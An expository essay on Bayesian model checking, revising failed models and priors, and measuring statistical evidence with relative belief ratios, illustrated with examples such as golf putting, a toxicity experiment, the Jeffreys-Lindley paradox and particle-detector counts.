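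Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the models that might be right. In their own work, they find that however many models they think of, there are others they missed and can't dismiss. Adding "none of the above" as one more hypothesis doesn't solve this, because that hypothesis gives no definite probability to the data. They also point out that scientists can see problems with a theory before they have a better one. By 1900, physicists knew that Newtonian physics could not account for Mercury's orbit, though they did not yet have relativity.

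Lindley's advice is good for alternatives that the analyst can name. For example, anyone about to analyse a series of yes-or-no trials can foresee that one trial might influence the next, and can allow for this with little extra work. The advice is harder to apply to faults that nobody foresees.

### Leaving room for the unforeseen

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) try to extend Bayesian reasoning to such cases. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive. This has a probability of $10^{-10}$ if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless, so the results favour a careless kitchen by a factor of 3.2 million. But 0.00032 is still so small that the inspector wonders whether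 her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

Wenmackers and Romeijn give a prior probability to a *catch-all*, which stands for every hypothesis that nobody has yet stated. They specify neither this prior nor the probability of the data under the catch-all. The inspector can still compare the two kinds of kitchen, because the unknown numbers cancel when she divides one posterior probability by the other. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes a prior for this hypothesis out of the catch-all's share, as if she had thought of it before the meal, and then applies Bayes' theorem to the five results. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

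The result depends heavily on the equal priors. An inspector who thinks contaminated strips are a thousand times rarer than careless kitchens would get odds of only about 3 to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates to set such priors, which helps if somebody has recorded how often strips fail. They also accept that the inspector can say how probable a careless kitchen is only on the assumption that one of her stated hypotheses is true.

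A more serious problem is that a Bayesian who keeps admitting new hypotheses may never settle on the truth. If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, their predictions will almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee if false hypotheses keep arriving. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of heads and the analyst's list already includes this hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis on which the next toss must be tails, and the analyst gives it a probability of 20%. Each time, the predicted chance of tails jumps to about 28%, though the true chance is 10%.

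Small priors don't prevent this, because people tend to design new hypotheses to fit the data they already have. After nine heads and one tail, a theory that implies exactly those ten results needs a prior of only 1/200 to reach a posterior of over 10%. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore the guarantee by limiting the total prior available for new hypotheses and giving them no credit for fitting old data. The five positive tests would then not count in favour of the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. This seems too harsh, since those tests are the reason for suspecting the strips. But the inspector could easily get new evidence by dipping a fresh strip in sterile water.

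Revising a model also means that later beliefs no longer follow from earlier ones by conditioning. Sterkenburg and de Heide recount that Colin Howson answered the charge that this is inconsistent over time with "so what?" He took Bayesian logic to govern only the step from prior to posterior. David Lewis's betting argument gives little reason to disagree, because the bookmaker in it would have to foresee a revision prompted by a hypothesis that no one has thought of yet.

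### Inference and criticism

George Box gave up the idea that one kind of reasoning was enough for statistical analysis, and he separated inference from criticism. In inference, the analyst assumes the model is true and calculates the posterior. In criticism, the analyst asks whether the data would be surprising if the model were true, which doesn't require a specific rival model. If the data would be surprising, the analyst looks for a better model and starts again.

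Gelman and Shalizi defend a version of this cycle with an analogy from economics, in which a "principal" employs an "agent" whom the principal can't fully trust. The agent is an imaginary Bayesian, nowadays software, who is certain that one of the distributions in the model is exactly right. The principal is the scientist, who knows the model is false and so has to supervise the agent. Model checking is part of that supervision, so it lies outside Bayesian updating. Gelman and Shalizi also treat the prior as another assumption to test rather than as anyone's real belief, since few statisticians believe their models.

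One of their examples concerns the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King first assumed that redistricting shifted the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. A graph showed that this model did not fit, and they replaced it without calculating a posterior probability for either model. Without redistricting, a state's earlier bias towards a party largely persisted, but after redistricting it mostly shrank. The main effect of redistricting was therefore to reduce bias towards either party, which the first model could not have shown.

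Mayo welcomes this approach but wants stronger evidence for the replacement model. In *Gelman at the PSA* (Mayo, 2016), her comments on a talk by Gelman, she argues that a good fit alone is poor evidence because it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits the data. Rejecting one model may point towards another, but the new model must then pass severe tests of its own. The redistricting graph was good evidence against a constant effect but weaker evidence for the exact form of the replacement, because the same graph had suggested that form.

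### Four attempts at a golf putt

In the 2026 book *Bayesian Workflow*, Gelman and colleagues illustrate the cycle with 16 case studies. One of them, *Model building and expansion* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2019), examines how a professional golfer's chance of holing a putt depends on distance.

The first model was a logistic curve, like the one for the toxin, and it fitted poorly. The second used geometry. If the hole has radius $R$, the ball has radius $r$ and the distance is $x$, the ball goes in when its angle is off by less than $\sin^{-1}((R-r)/x)$. With normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the chance of success is

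$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\sin^{-1}((R-r)/x)}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

This model has one unknown number instead of two, but it fitted much better. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 1.53 degrees, which gives a 31% chance of success from ten feet.

Several years later, Gelman and Vehtari received a larger data set with putts from up to 75 feet. Beyond 20 feet, golfers did worse than the geometric model predicted, because they also have to hit the ball with the right force. A third model, from the golf researcher Mark Broadie, assumes that players aim one foot past the hole and that the ball drops in if it would otherwise have stopped no more than three feet past the hole. For a 50-foot putt, the geometric model gives a 6% chance of success and Broadie's gives about 2%.

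The third model still fitted badly at middle distances. Gelman and Vehtari suspected that the very short putts, which were the most numerous, had too much influence on the fit. They revised the model again, but Gelman admitted in *Hierarchical model golf putting struggle* (2022) that the final version "has a hack" and that he was having trouble fitting a cleaner one.

Each improvement came from thinking about golf, and no formula for updating beliefs would have produced it. The new data were also a much harder test than the old. The geometric model had looked good on the putts that Gelman and Vehtari used to compare it with the logistic curve, but those putts could not show how well it would work at 50 feet.

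### What free revision costs

If someone tests 20 true hypotheses at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

An analyst who runs 20 independent checks on a correct model, each at the 5% level, will see at least one fail 64% of the time, and may then replace the model with a worse one. Running each check at the 0.25% level would bring the overall chance down to about 5%, but the analyst has to know how many checks there are to set that level.

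Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that the danger remains even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a researcher has data on five age groups. The researcher plots the results, sees that the drug seems to have helped people in their forties most, and tests only that group at the 5% level. If the groups are independent, the chance of a false alarm is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. With different data the researcher would have tested another group, but the p-value is valid only if they would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". It requires no dishonesty, and the researcher may not notice that there was a choice.

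Selection also makes intervals less reliable. Suppose researchers calculate ordinary 95% intervals but report them only when the estimate differs significantly from zero. The next table shows the effect when the errors are normally distributed.

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result | Reported intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 60% |
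| 1 | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 95% |

If only statistically significant estimates are reported and the true effect is half a standard error, every reported estimate is at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect, and about 9% have the wrong sign. Similar errors occur when an analyst drops nonsignificant predictors from a regression and reports ordinary intervals for the rest.

One solution is to make the intervals wide enough to allow for any choice the analyst might make. For 20 independent estimates, they must extend 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Richard Berk and colleagues worked out such intervals for regression in 2013. But these intervals apply only if the analyst can list the possible choices in advance, and they are wider than necessary when the analyst actually had few choices.

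Bayesians face the same problem even if they avoid p-values. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, warn that someone who expands a model whenever it fails to fit is in effect ruling out data patterns that are legitimate but unlikely. The final posterior doesn't account for this, and they say that their own workflow "is not fully Bayesian". Where possible, they would combine all the candidate models into one larger model or average their predictions. For the drug, this could mean estimating all five age groups together, with a prior that pulls extreme results towards the average. If that prior is right, the posterior for people in their forties needs no correction for the researcher's interest in them, because it already uses the data from every group.

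### Replacing a failed prior

A prior is easier to repair than a model, because an analyst can plan the repair before seeing any data. Evans suggests drawing up a sequence of progressively weaker priors, starting with the elicited one. The analyst then moves along the sequence until a prior does not conflict with the data. Evans and Jang call one prior weaker than another if the analyst should expect it to conflict with the data less often.

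In the earlier example, 20 measurements averaged 3 and the prior for their mean was standard normal, which gave a tail probability of 0.003. Suppose the next prior in the sequence has a standard deviation of 2. The tail probability becomes

$$2\left\{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{4 + 0.05}}\right)\right\} = 0.14,$$

so the analyst stops there, and the posterior mean rises from 2.86 to 2.96. The second prior is weaker in Evans and Jang's sense. If the first prior were right, a check at the 5% level would reject it 5% of the time, but would reject the second only about 0.01% of the time.

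Evans says that, strictly speaking, the final prior doesn't depend on the data, because the analyst ranked the priors without them. This is only partly convincing, because the data did not affect the ranking but they determined which prior the analyst used. As with priors from language models, mixing the priors with weights fixed in advance would avoid this objection. With equal initial weights here, the data raise the wider prior's weight to 92%.

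A wider prior is not always a weaker one, as the very wide priors on the logistic coefficients showed. How weak each prior is must therefore be ranked by what it implies about the data. Evans acknowledges that there is no definitive method for dealing with prior-data conflict.

### Fresh data and larger models

*Data splitting* is the simplest way to revise a model without misleading anyone. The analyst uses one part of the data to find a model and choose a prior, and the other part to draw conclusions. Because the analyst chose the prior before using the second part, conditioning on that part works as usual. Error rates are also correct, provided the two parts are independent and the analyst doesn't revise the model again.

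However, splitting the data in half makes intervals about 41% wider. With the 20 animals, each half would have only two or three per dose, too few to suggest a new curve or to test one. The two halves may also share a fault. If a laboratory mislabelled a dose, the error would affect both halves, so comparing them would not reveal it. New data from another laboratory would be a better test, as the longer putts were for the golf model.

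*Model expansion* uses all the data. The analyst builds a larger model that includes two competing models as special cases, instead of choosing between them. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of two theories of voting. In one, people choose the party closest to their own views, and in the other, they prefer a party that takes a strong position on their side. An expanded model could let voters do some of each.

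Linero (2025), in *Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference*, recommends expanding the model before anything goes wrong. For a linear regression, the expanded model is

$$y = x^\top \beta + r(x) + \text{noise},$$

where $x^\top \beta$ is the usual linear part and $r$ is a flexible function that can take almost any shape. The prior pulls $r$ strongly towards zero. One version gives a large prior probability to $r$ being exactly zero, in which case the model is an ordinary linear regression. If the estimated $r$ turns out to be large, the analyst learns that the linear model fits badly and already has a replacement. Since the analyst specified everything in advance, no revision has taken place.

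Linero proves that, under certain conditions, this protection does not reduce accuracy in large samples. If the linear model is correct, the posterior comes to favour it, and the estimates of $\beta$ are as accurate as if the analyst had known that it was correct. In simulations, a version that builds $r$ from many small decision trees did as well as linear regression when the truth was linear, and much better when it was not.

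Linero does not present this as a complete solution. The function $r$ can correct the shape of a curve but not the assumption that observations are independent, so it would not have helped with the trials that switched only three times. It also needs enough data. An analyst could add $r(x)$ to the log-odds of death in the toxicity experiment, but five animals at each of four doses would hardly move it from its prior. An analyst also can't keep expanding the model indefinitely. Gelman and Shalizi think that a model containing everything compatible with our knowledge would be too complicated to use or interpret.

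### Trusting a wrong model less

Some statisticians keep the wrong model but learn from it more cautiously. A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\, f_\theta(x)^\eta.$$

Power-scaling also raises the likelihood to a power, but it does so to measure how sensitive the posterior is, whereas here the result replaces the posterior. Suppose a clerk records every toss of a coin twice, so that 50 tosses with 30 heads are recorded as 100 tosses with 60 heads. With a uniform prior, the ordinary posterior for the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.048. Setting $\eta = 1/2$ increases it to 0.067, the same as the 50 real tosses would have given.

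In most problems, nobody knows the right value of $\eta$. In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed choosing it by how well the tempered posterior predicts each observation from the ones before it. Tempering largely fixed a problem they had found in ordinary Bayesian regression. When the model assumed equal noise everywhere but some observations were much noisier than others, the posterior could favour needlessly complicated models that predicted poorly, even though a simple model on the list would have predicted well.

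Tempering can't supply a value that the model left out. For the coin with 90 heads in 100 tosses, setting $\eta = 1/2$ reduces the odds on 3/4 over 1/2 from more than three trillion to one to about 1.3 million to one, but both values are still false. A tempered posterior also doesn't come from conditioning on the data, Evans's first rule of inference, so Evans could not accept it as a statement of belief.

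Neither Evans's theory nor any other has a general method for repairing a failed model. One reason is that a failed check seldom identifies the fault. For example, the trials that switched only three times ended with eight zeros in a row, which could have happened because each result influenced the next or because the chance of a one had drifted downwards. The ones should eventually return at about their old rate under the first explanation, but they may not under the second. To choose between these models, the analyst would have to find out how the trials were run, or run more of them.

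## When do data count for or against a hypothesis?

After the checks and any repairs, the analyst takes the model and the prior as given and asks what the data are evidence for. Evans answers with three rules. The first is conditioning, which replaces prior probabilities with posterior ones. The second is the *principle of evidence*: data are evidence for a claim if they raise its probability, evidence against it if they lower its probability, and no evidence either way if they leave it unchanged. The third measures the evidence by the *relative belief ratio*. For a claim $A$ and data $C$, this is

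$$RB(A \mid C) = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A)},$$

so a ratio above 1 is evidence for $A$ and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Four heads in five tosses raised the probability of a trick coin from 0.33 to 0.56, a ratio of 1.68. The ratio for a fair coin was 0.66.

Whether data count for or against a hypothesis depends on how they change its probability, not on how large that probability is. Suppose one person in a city of a million committed a crime and left DNA with a trait that a thousand residents share. For a resident with the trait, the probability of guilt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1,000. The trait is evidence of guilt, even though this resident is almost certainly innocent. Evans uses an example like this to explain the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that a guilty person has the trait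 (here 1) with the probability that a person with the trait is guilty. On Evans's account, the prosecutor is right that the trait is evidence of guilt but wrong about how strong that evidence is.

The principle is old in philosophy, and Karl Popper thought it was the obvious criterion of support, but Peter Achinstein rejected it. Buying one ticket in a lottery of a million raises your chance of winning, but Achinstein denied that it is evidence that you will win, because he thought evidence must make a claim more probable than not. Evans can reply that the ticket is extremely weak evidence. This reply requires measuring how strong evidence is separately from whether it counts for or against a claim.

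### Estimates and strength

By Bayes' theorem, the relative belief ratio for a parameter value is its likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood:

$$RB(\theta \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\theta \mid x)}{\pi(\theta)} = \frac{f_\theta(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The value with the highest likelihood therefore has the most evidence in its favour. When the analyst is interested in only part of the parameter, such as the slope of the toxicity curve, the numerator is the likelihood averaged over the rest of the parameter, weighted by the prior.

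Since $m(x)$ is the average likelihood under the prior, a value has evidence in its favour exactly when it fits the data better than average. Evans calls the set of all such values the *plausible region*. It can't contain every value, because they can't all fit better than average. Its size and posterior probability together indicate how accurate the estimate is.

In the earlier example of four heads in five tosses, with a uniform prior on the chance of heads $\theta$, the ratio is $30\,\theta^4(1-\theta)$. It is highest at $\theta = 0.8$, where it is about 2.5. The plausible region runs from 0.51 to 0.96 and has a posterior probability of 0.86. A fair coin lies just outside this region, with a ratio of 0.94.

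To measure the strength of the evidence about a hypothesised value $\theta_0$, Evans uses

$$\Pi\{RB(\theta \mid x) \le RB(\theta_0 \mid x) \mid x\},$$

the posterior probability that the true value has no more evidence in its favour than $\theta_0$ has. If the ratio for $\theta_0$ is below 1 and this probability is small, the evidence against $\theta_0$ is strong. If the ratio is above 1 and the probability is large, the evidence for it is strong. For the fair coin it is 0.13, so the evidence against fairness is weak.

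The strength cannot exceed the ratio. If a value's ratio is at most $r$, its posterior probability is at most $r$ times its prior probability. The prior probabilities of all such values sum to at most 1, so their posterior probabilities sum to at most $r$. A ratio near zero is therefore always strong evidence against a value, but a large ratio is not always strong evidence for one, as the DNA example shows.

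When the parameter is continuous and the hypothesis is exactly true, the strength remains equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as data accumulate, instead of settling near 1. Evans fixes this by replacing the single value with a small interval around it, based on the difference that matters, $\delta$.

### Rival measures

A *p-value* has no natural dividing line. Many fields use 0.05, some researchers have proposed 0.005, and particle physicists use about 0.0000006. At any threshold, a p-value can count only against a hypothesis, and in a large sample it may do so because of a trivial departure from that hypothesis. With a million measurements whose standard deviation is 1, a true mean of 0.005 would typically give a p-value small enough to reject a mean of zero even at the particle physicists' threshold. The threshold limits false alarms if the analyst fixes the sample size in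 advance. Someone who tests at the 5% level after 50 measurements and, if the result is not significant, again after 100 has an 8.3% chance of a false alarm.

*E-values* remove this last problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For example, a bettor's total starts at \$1 and is multiplied by 1.5 after each head and by 0.5 after each tail. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. The chance that the total ever reaches \$20 is then at most 5%, no matter when the tossing stops. After four heads and a tail, the total is \$2.53. But Evans points out that the threshold of 20 is as arbitrary as 0.05.

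The \$2.53 is also the *likelihood ratio* of the trick coin to the fair one. Likelihood ratios between two fixed values are e-values, so the chance that the data favour a particular false value over the true one by a factor of 8 or more is at most 1/8. A ratio of 1 separates data that favour one value from data that favour the other. Royall's approach has no such dividing point for a single value against all its rivals, so he needed benchmarks such as 8 and 32.

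Royall's approach also has trouble when a model includes quantities that are not of interest. The usual remedy is the *profile likelihood*, which sets each of these to the value that fits best. In Evans's example, measurements vary around zero with an unknown variance. Ten measurements whose squares add up to 10 give an estimated variance of 1. If the analyst also plans to predict ten future measurements, and sets them to their best-fitting values, the estimate falls to 0.5 without any new data.

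A *posterior probability* is easy to interpret, but it mixes the evidence with the analyst's prior beliefs. It can also give odd answers when used to select a single best value. Suppose a tack lands point up six times in 20 tosses, and the analyst has a uniform prior. The most probable sequence for the next 20 tosses is then all point down. Al-Labadi and colleagues show that the relative belief ratio instead favours sequences with six point-up landings, with a plausible range of two to ten. The most probable number of point-up landings is also six, so the posterior gives a sensible answer here when used to predict the number rather than the sequence. Posterior probabilities limit error only on average, and only if the prior is right.

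The *Bayes factor* is the closest alternative to the relative belief ratio, since it is above 1 whenever that ratio is. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, argue against reading its size as the strength of the evidence. On Harold Jeffreys's scale, a Bayes factor above 100 is decisive. For the resident with the DNA trait, the Bayes factor is about 1,001, but the probability of guilt is only 0.001.

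The Bayes factor is undefined for a single value of a continuous parameter, because that value has a prior probability of zero. Statisticians usually give the value a lump of prior probability, such as one half. The resulting Bayes factor equals the relative belief ratio, which needs no lump, as long as the priors with and without the lump agree about everything else. If they disagree, the Bayes factor can give odd results. With two measurements, an unknown variance and one common type of prior, the relative belief ratio falls towards zero as the average of the measurements moves away from the hypothesised mean and their scatter stays the same, but the Bayes factor can't fall below about 0.19.

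| Measure | Line between for and against | Can it support a single value? | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | Conventional, such as 0.05 | No | 5% false rejections, with a fixed sample size |
| e-value | Conventional, such as 20 | No | 5% false rejections, whenever the analyst stops |
| Likelihood ratio | 1, but only between two values | Only against a named rival | Favours a given false rival by a factor of 8 at most 1/8 of the time |
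| Posterior probability | None | Yes, but mixed with prior belief | Correct on average if the prior is right |
| Bayes factor | 1 | Yes | Falls to 1/20 for a true value at most 5% of the time |
| Relative belief ratio | 1 | Yes | Falls to 1/20 for a true value at most 5% of the time |

The last two limits hold because the inverse of either ratio is an e-value for a single hypothesised value. If the model has other unknown quantities, the limits are averages over their prior. They restrict only strong evidence against a true value, not weak evidence against it or evidence for a false value.

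### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose 20 measurements come from a bell curve with a known variance of 1, and the hypothesis is that its mean is zero. The measurements average 0.56, which is $z = 2.5$ standard errors from zero, so the p-value is 0.012. A Bayesian gives the mean a normal prior centred on zero with variance $v$. The relative belief ratio for zero, which here equals the usual Bayes factor, is

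$$RB(0 \mid x) = \sqrt{1 + nv}\; \exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2} \cdot \frac{nv}{1 + nv}\right).$$

| Prior variance | Ratio for a mean of zero | Ratio for a mean of 0.56 | Plausible region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 5.3 | 0.15 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 45 | −0.06 to 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 447 | −0.22 to 1.34 |

The same data are evidence against a mean of zero under the first prior and for it under the other two. An analyst who put half the prior probability on zero and spread the rest according to the widest prior would end up 95% sure that the mean was zero, even though most journals would accept the p-value as grounds for rejecting that hypothesis.

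The square root in the formula causes this. A wide prior puts most of its probability on means that fit the data badly, such as 50 or −80, so the average likelihood falls. The likelihood at zero stays the same, so zero looks better by comparison. Every other value near the data also looks better, and under the widest prior a mean of 0.56 does more than 20 times better than zero.

Jeffreys discussed the problem in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. The problem also appears when the prior stays the same and the sample grows. With $v = 1$ and a p-value of exactly 0.05, the ratio for zero is 0.58 with 10 measurements, 1.09 with 50 and 1.50 with 100, so Evans counts the first result as evidence against zero and the other two as evidence for it. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this dependence on sample size the deep issue.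 It says that there is no contradiction, because the p-value and the Bayes factor are different quantities, but that "paradox" is still an apt word, as it is for the twin paradox in relativity.

Statisticians have drawn different lessons from the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Villa and Walker (2015) argue in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that simple mathematics is enough to deal with the problem and that philosophical arguments are irrelevant. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) describes it as both a dividing line between frequentists and Bayesians and a warning about improper priors in testing. The warning follows from the formula, because the ratio grows without limit as $v$ does.

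*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) instead attributes the paradox to a conflict between statistical and practical significance. This explanation works well for huge samples. With a million measurements, a $z$ of 2.5 means an average of 0.0025, which may be close enough to zero for any purpose. But the explanation doesn't account for the table above, where the average is 0.56 throughout and only the prior changes.

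Evans first responds by calculating the strength of the evidence. With the two wider priors it is 0.012, nearly the same as the p-value. There is evidence for zero, but the posterior probability is almost 99% that the true mean has more evidence in its favour than zero has. This removes most of the practical disagreement, although many readers would be surprised that such a result counts as evidence for zero.

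### Was the answer likely in advance?

Evans's fuller explanation uses the two kinds of bias. Write $M(\cdot \mid \psi)$ for the probability of future data $X$ if the quantity of interest has the value $\psi$. The *bias against* a hypothesis $\psi_0$ is the chance of failing to get evidence for it when it is true:

$$M\{RB(\psi_0 \mid X) \le 1 \mid \psi_0\}.$$

The *bias in favour* is the highest chance of failing to get evidence against it when it is false by at least the difference that matters:

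$$\sup_{|\psi - \psi_0| \ge \delta} M\{RB(\psi_0 \mid X) \ge 1 \mid \psi\}.$$

The biases resemble the type I and type II errors of frequentist testing, which are rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one.

In the bell-curve example, the data are evidence against zero only if $z$ is further from zero than a threshold $c$, where

$$c^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1}{nv}\right)\log(1 + nv).$$

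With 20 measurements, the threshold $c$ is 1.79 when the prior variance is 1, 2.76 when it is 100 and 3.49 when it is 10,000. The observed $z$ of 2.5 exceeds only the first of these thresholds. A frequentist testing at the 5% level would use 1.96 each time. By widening the prior, the analyst has made it much harder to get evidence against zero, probably without meaning to.

The next table gives both biases when the smallest difference that matters is 0.5.

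| Measurements | Bias against, $v = 1$ | Bias in favour, $v = 1$ | Bias against, $v = 100$ | Bias in favour, $v = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 63% | 1.3% | 92% |
| 20 | 7% | 33% | 0.6% | 70% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 6% | 0.4% | 27% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

If the true mean is 0.5, a study with 20 measurements and the wider prior would fail to find evidence against zero 70% of the time, so evidence for zero from such a study means little. As the prior variance grows without limit, the bias in favour of zero approaches 100% and the bias against it approaches zero. Changing the prior only exchanges one bias for the other, but more data reduce both, so Evans advises eliciting the prior, deciding on $\delta$ and then choosing the sample size.

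A prior that favours a value makes it harder to get evidence for that value, because a probability that is already high is harder to raise. For example, with $v = 1$ and 20 measurements, the bias against zero is 7% if the prior is centred on zero and 4% if it is centred on 1.

The same calculations give error rates for estimation. With $v = 1$ and 20 measurements, the plausible region contains the true mean 95% of the time on average over the prior, and at least 92.6% of the time whatever the true mean is. A frequentist can therefore use the region as a confidence interval.

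This is a good explanation of the paradox, but it doesn't show that the wide prior gives a wrong answer. If someone really thought the mean could easily be 10 or −15, an average of 0.56 would be very close to zero, and values around zero would reasonably gain probability. The problem arises when analysts choose a wide prior to seem cautious but don't believe what it implies. Under Mayo's severity requirement, a result this easy to get would not be evidence for zero at all, whereas Evans calls it evidence from an unreliable study.

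### The toxin

In their analysis of the 20 animals, Al-Labadi and colleagues used the prior elicited from an imaginary expert and found a relative belief ratio of 0.021 for a slope of zero, with a strength of 0.001. This is strong evidence that the chance of death depends on the dose.

To calculate the biases, they set $\delta$ at 0.01. The bias against a zero slope was 0.22 and the bias in favour was 0.78. The bias in favour is high largely because $\delta$ is so small. A slope of 0.01 changes the death rate by at most half a percentage point between log-doses of −1 and 1, which is too small to detect in an experiment on 20 animals. With that slope, the data would therefore favour a zero slope about as often as if the slope were zero, which is 78% of the time. With a slope of 5, the data would favour a zero slope 0.6% of the time.

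The evidence went against a zero slope, so the bias against is the more relevant of the two biases. If the slope had been zero, the experiment would have failed to support it 22% of the time. But it would have produced a ratio as low as 0.021 at most 2.1% of the time, averaged over the prior for the intercept, so bias does not explain this result well.

The size of the slope is much less certain. The estimate is 7.31, and the plausible region, which runs from 1.14 to 30.48, has a posterior probability of 0.83. The prior passed its check even though the estimate is almost nine standard deviations above the prior mean, because there were too few animals to reveal the conflict. The observed counts were far more probable under steeper curves than under the gentler ones the prior favoured, but they were not especially unusual for the gentler curves.

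The estimate and the posterior therefore disagree. The relative belief ratio for a slope hardly depends on that slope's prior, so the estimate follows the data. The posterior still follows the prior, and puts the probability of a slope above 5 at less than one in a million. Someone who accepted all the ingredients would have to report 7.31 as the best-supported slope while being practically certain that the true slope was smaller. The same disagreement makes the 0.83 misleading, since nearly all of it comes from slopes near the bottom of the plausible region.

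An analyst who noticed this should doubt the prior, whatever the check's result, and try a weaker one. Al-Labadi and colleagues mention one that would avoid a conflict, in which the intercept and slope have independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.702. The conclusion that deaths rise with the dose is reasonably secure, but estimating how steeply they rise would require more animals.

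### Evidence for A but against "A or B"

The principle of evidence has a consequence that many people find unacceptable. Suppose a painting has disappeared, and the probabilities are 0.1 that Ann took it, 0.4 that Bob did and 0.5 that it was somebody else. A witness then establishes that the thief had brown eyes. Ann has brown eyes and Bob doesn't, and there is a 0.6 chance that another thief would have them. The probability of brown eyes was therefore

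$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4.$$

The probability that Ann is guilty rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, a ratio of 2.5. Bob is now ruled out, so the probability that the thief was Ann or Bob falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a ratio of 0.5. The witness has given evidence that Ann did it and evidence against "Ann or Bob did it", even though the first claim implies the second.

Michael Lavine and Mark Schervish made this criticism of Bayes factors (here 3 and 1/3) in 1999. They held that a measure of support should never give less support to a claim than to another claim that implies it. On their view, a Bayes factor measures a change in support and should not be read as the support itself.

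Evans accepts the arithmetic and denies that anything is wrong. Probabilities do obey Lavine and Schervish's rule, and "Ann or Bob" is still at least as probable as "Ann". But Evans measures evidence by a change in probability, and there is no reason for changes to obey the same rule. The ratio for "A or B", when both can't be true, is an average of the two separate ratios, weighted by their prior probabilities. Here it is

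$$0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.5,$$

because Bob accounted for 80% of the prior probability that it was one of the two. The news about Bob was bad enough to outweigh the news about Ann.

Al-Labadi and colleagues give a more everyday example. Learning that a randomly chosen person supports vaccination could be evidence that they are a graduate over 20, but weaker evidence that they are over 20, or even evidence against it. This depends on how many people over 20 are graduates and on what non-graduates over 20 think of vaccination.

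The reply is convincing as a defence of the ratio, and it concedes Lavine and Schervish's main point, that the ratio measures change. But it weakens Evans's comparison with logic. A proof of A is also a proof of "A or B", and of anything else that follows from A. Someone using relative belief has to calculate the evidence for each consequence separately. For example, evidence for a slope of exactly 2 isn't necessarily evidence for a positive slope.

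### Counting new particles

Evans and Zheng apply the theory to counts from a particle detector, which combine background noise with a possible new signal. Physicists often report the signal with an interval that Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins devised in 1998. The interval has a guaranteed confidence level and never includes negative signals, which are impossible.

Evans and Zheng object that these intervals can leave out values that fit the data better than some they include. One of their examples comes from a table in Feldman and Cousins's paper, where a quantity that can't be negative is measured with standard deviation 1. For a measurement of 1.70, the 95% interval is 0.06 to 3.66. It leaves out 0.05, which is 1.65 from the measurement, but includes 3.60, which is 1.90 away. A plausible region never does this, because it contains every value whose likelihood is above a fixed level.

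The Feldman–Cousins interval also behaves oddly when the detector records no events, because its upper limit then generally falls as the expected background rises. If there were no events, there were no background events either, so the expected background provides no information about the signal. The plausible interval correctly does not depend on it.

The main numerical comparison is less reliable. In a simulation with a true signal of 5 and a known background of 1, ten counts added up to 57. At 90% confidence, the plausible interval was 3.33 to 6.34, and Evans and Zheng give the Feldman–Cousins interval as 3.50 to 5.13. That upper limit can't be right. If the signal were 5.5, a total of 57 or less would occur about 18% of the time, so the Feldman–Cousins interval has to include 5.5. Its upper limit should be about 6, which makes the two intervals quite similar. If the paper's larger simulations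 used the same calculation, they make the Feldman–Cousins method look worse than it is.

Evans and Zheng acknowledge that the theory can mislead when noise dominates. They analysed the same total of 57 as if the background were about 5 and the true signal 1. The ratio for no signal was 1.76, which is evidence for a false hypothesis, though the strength of that evidence was only 0.18. The plausible interval, 0 to 1.87, still contained the true value. They had calculated beforehand that a study of this size would fail to find evidence against "no signal" up to 13% of the time when the signal was 1 or more. With 25 counts instead of ten, that figure would have been 0.7%.

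Evans and Zheng's last example uses real data from KARMEN, an experiment that looked for neutrinos changing from one type to another. The first run recorded no events, though physicists expected 2.88 from the background, and the second recorded 11 when they expected 12.3. Evans and Zheng used the posterior from the first run as the prior for the second. Depending on the original prior, the upper limit of the plausible interval for the signal ranged from 0.73 to 2.74 after the first run, but only from 0.49 to 0.73 after the second.

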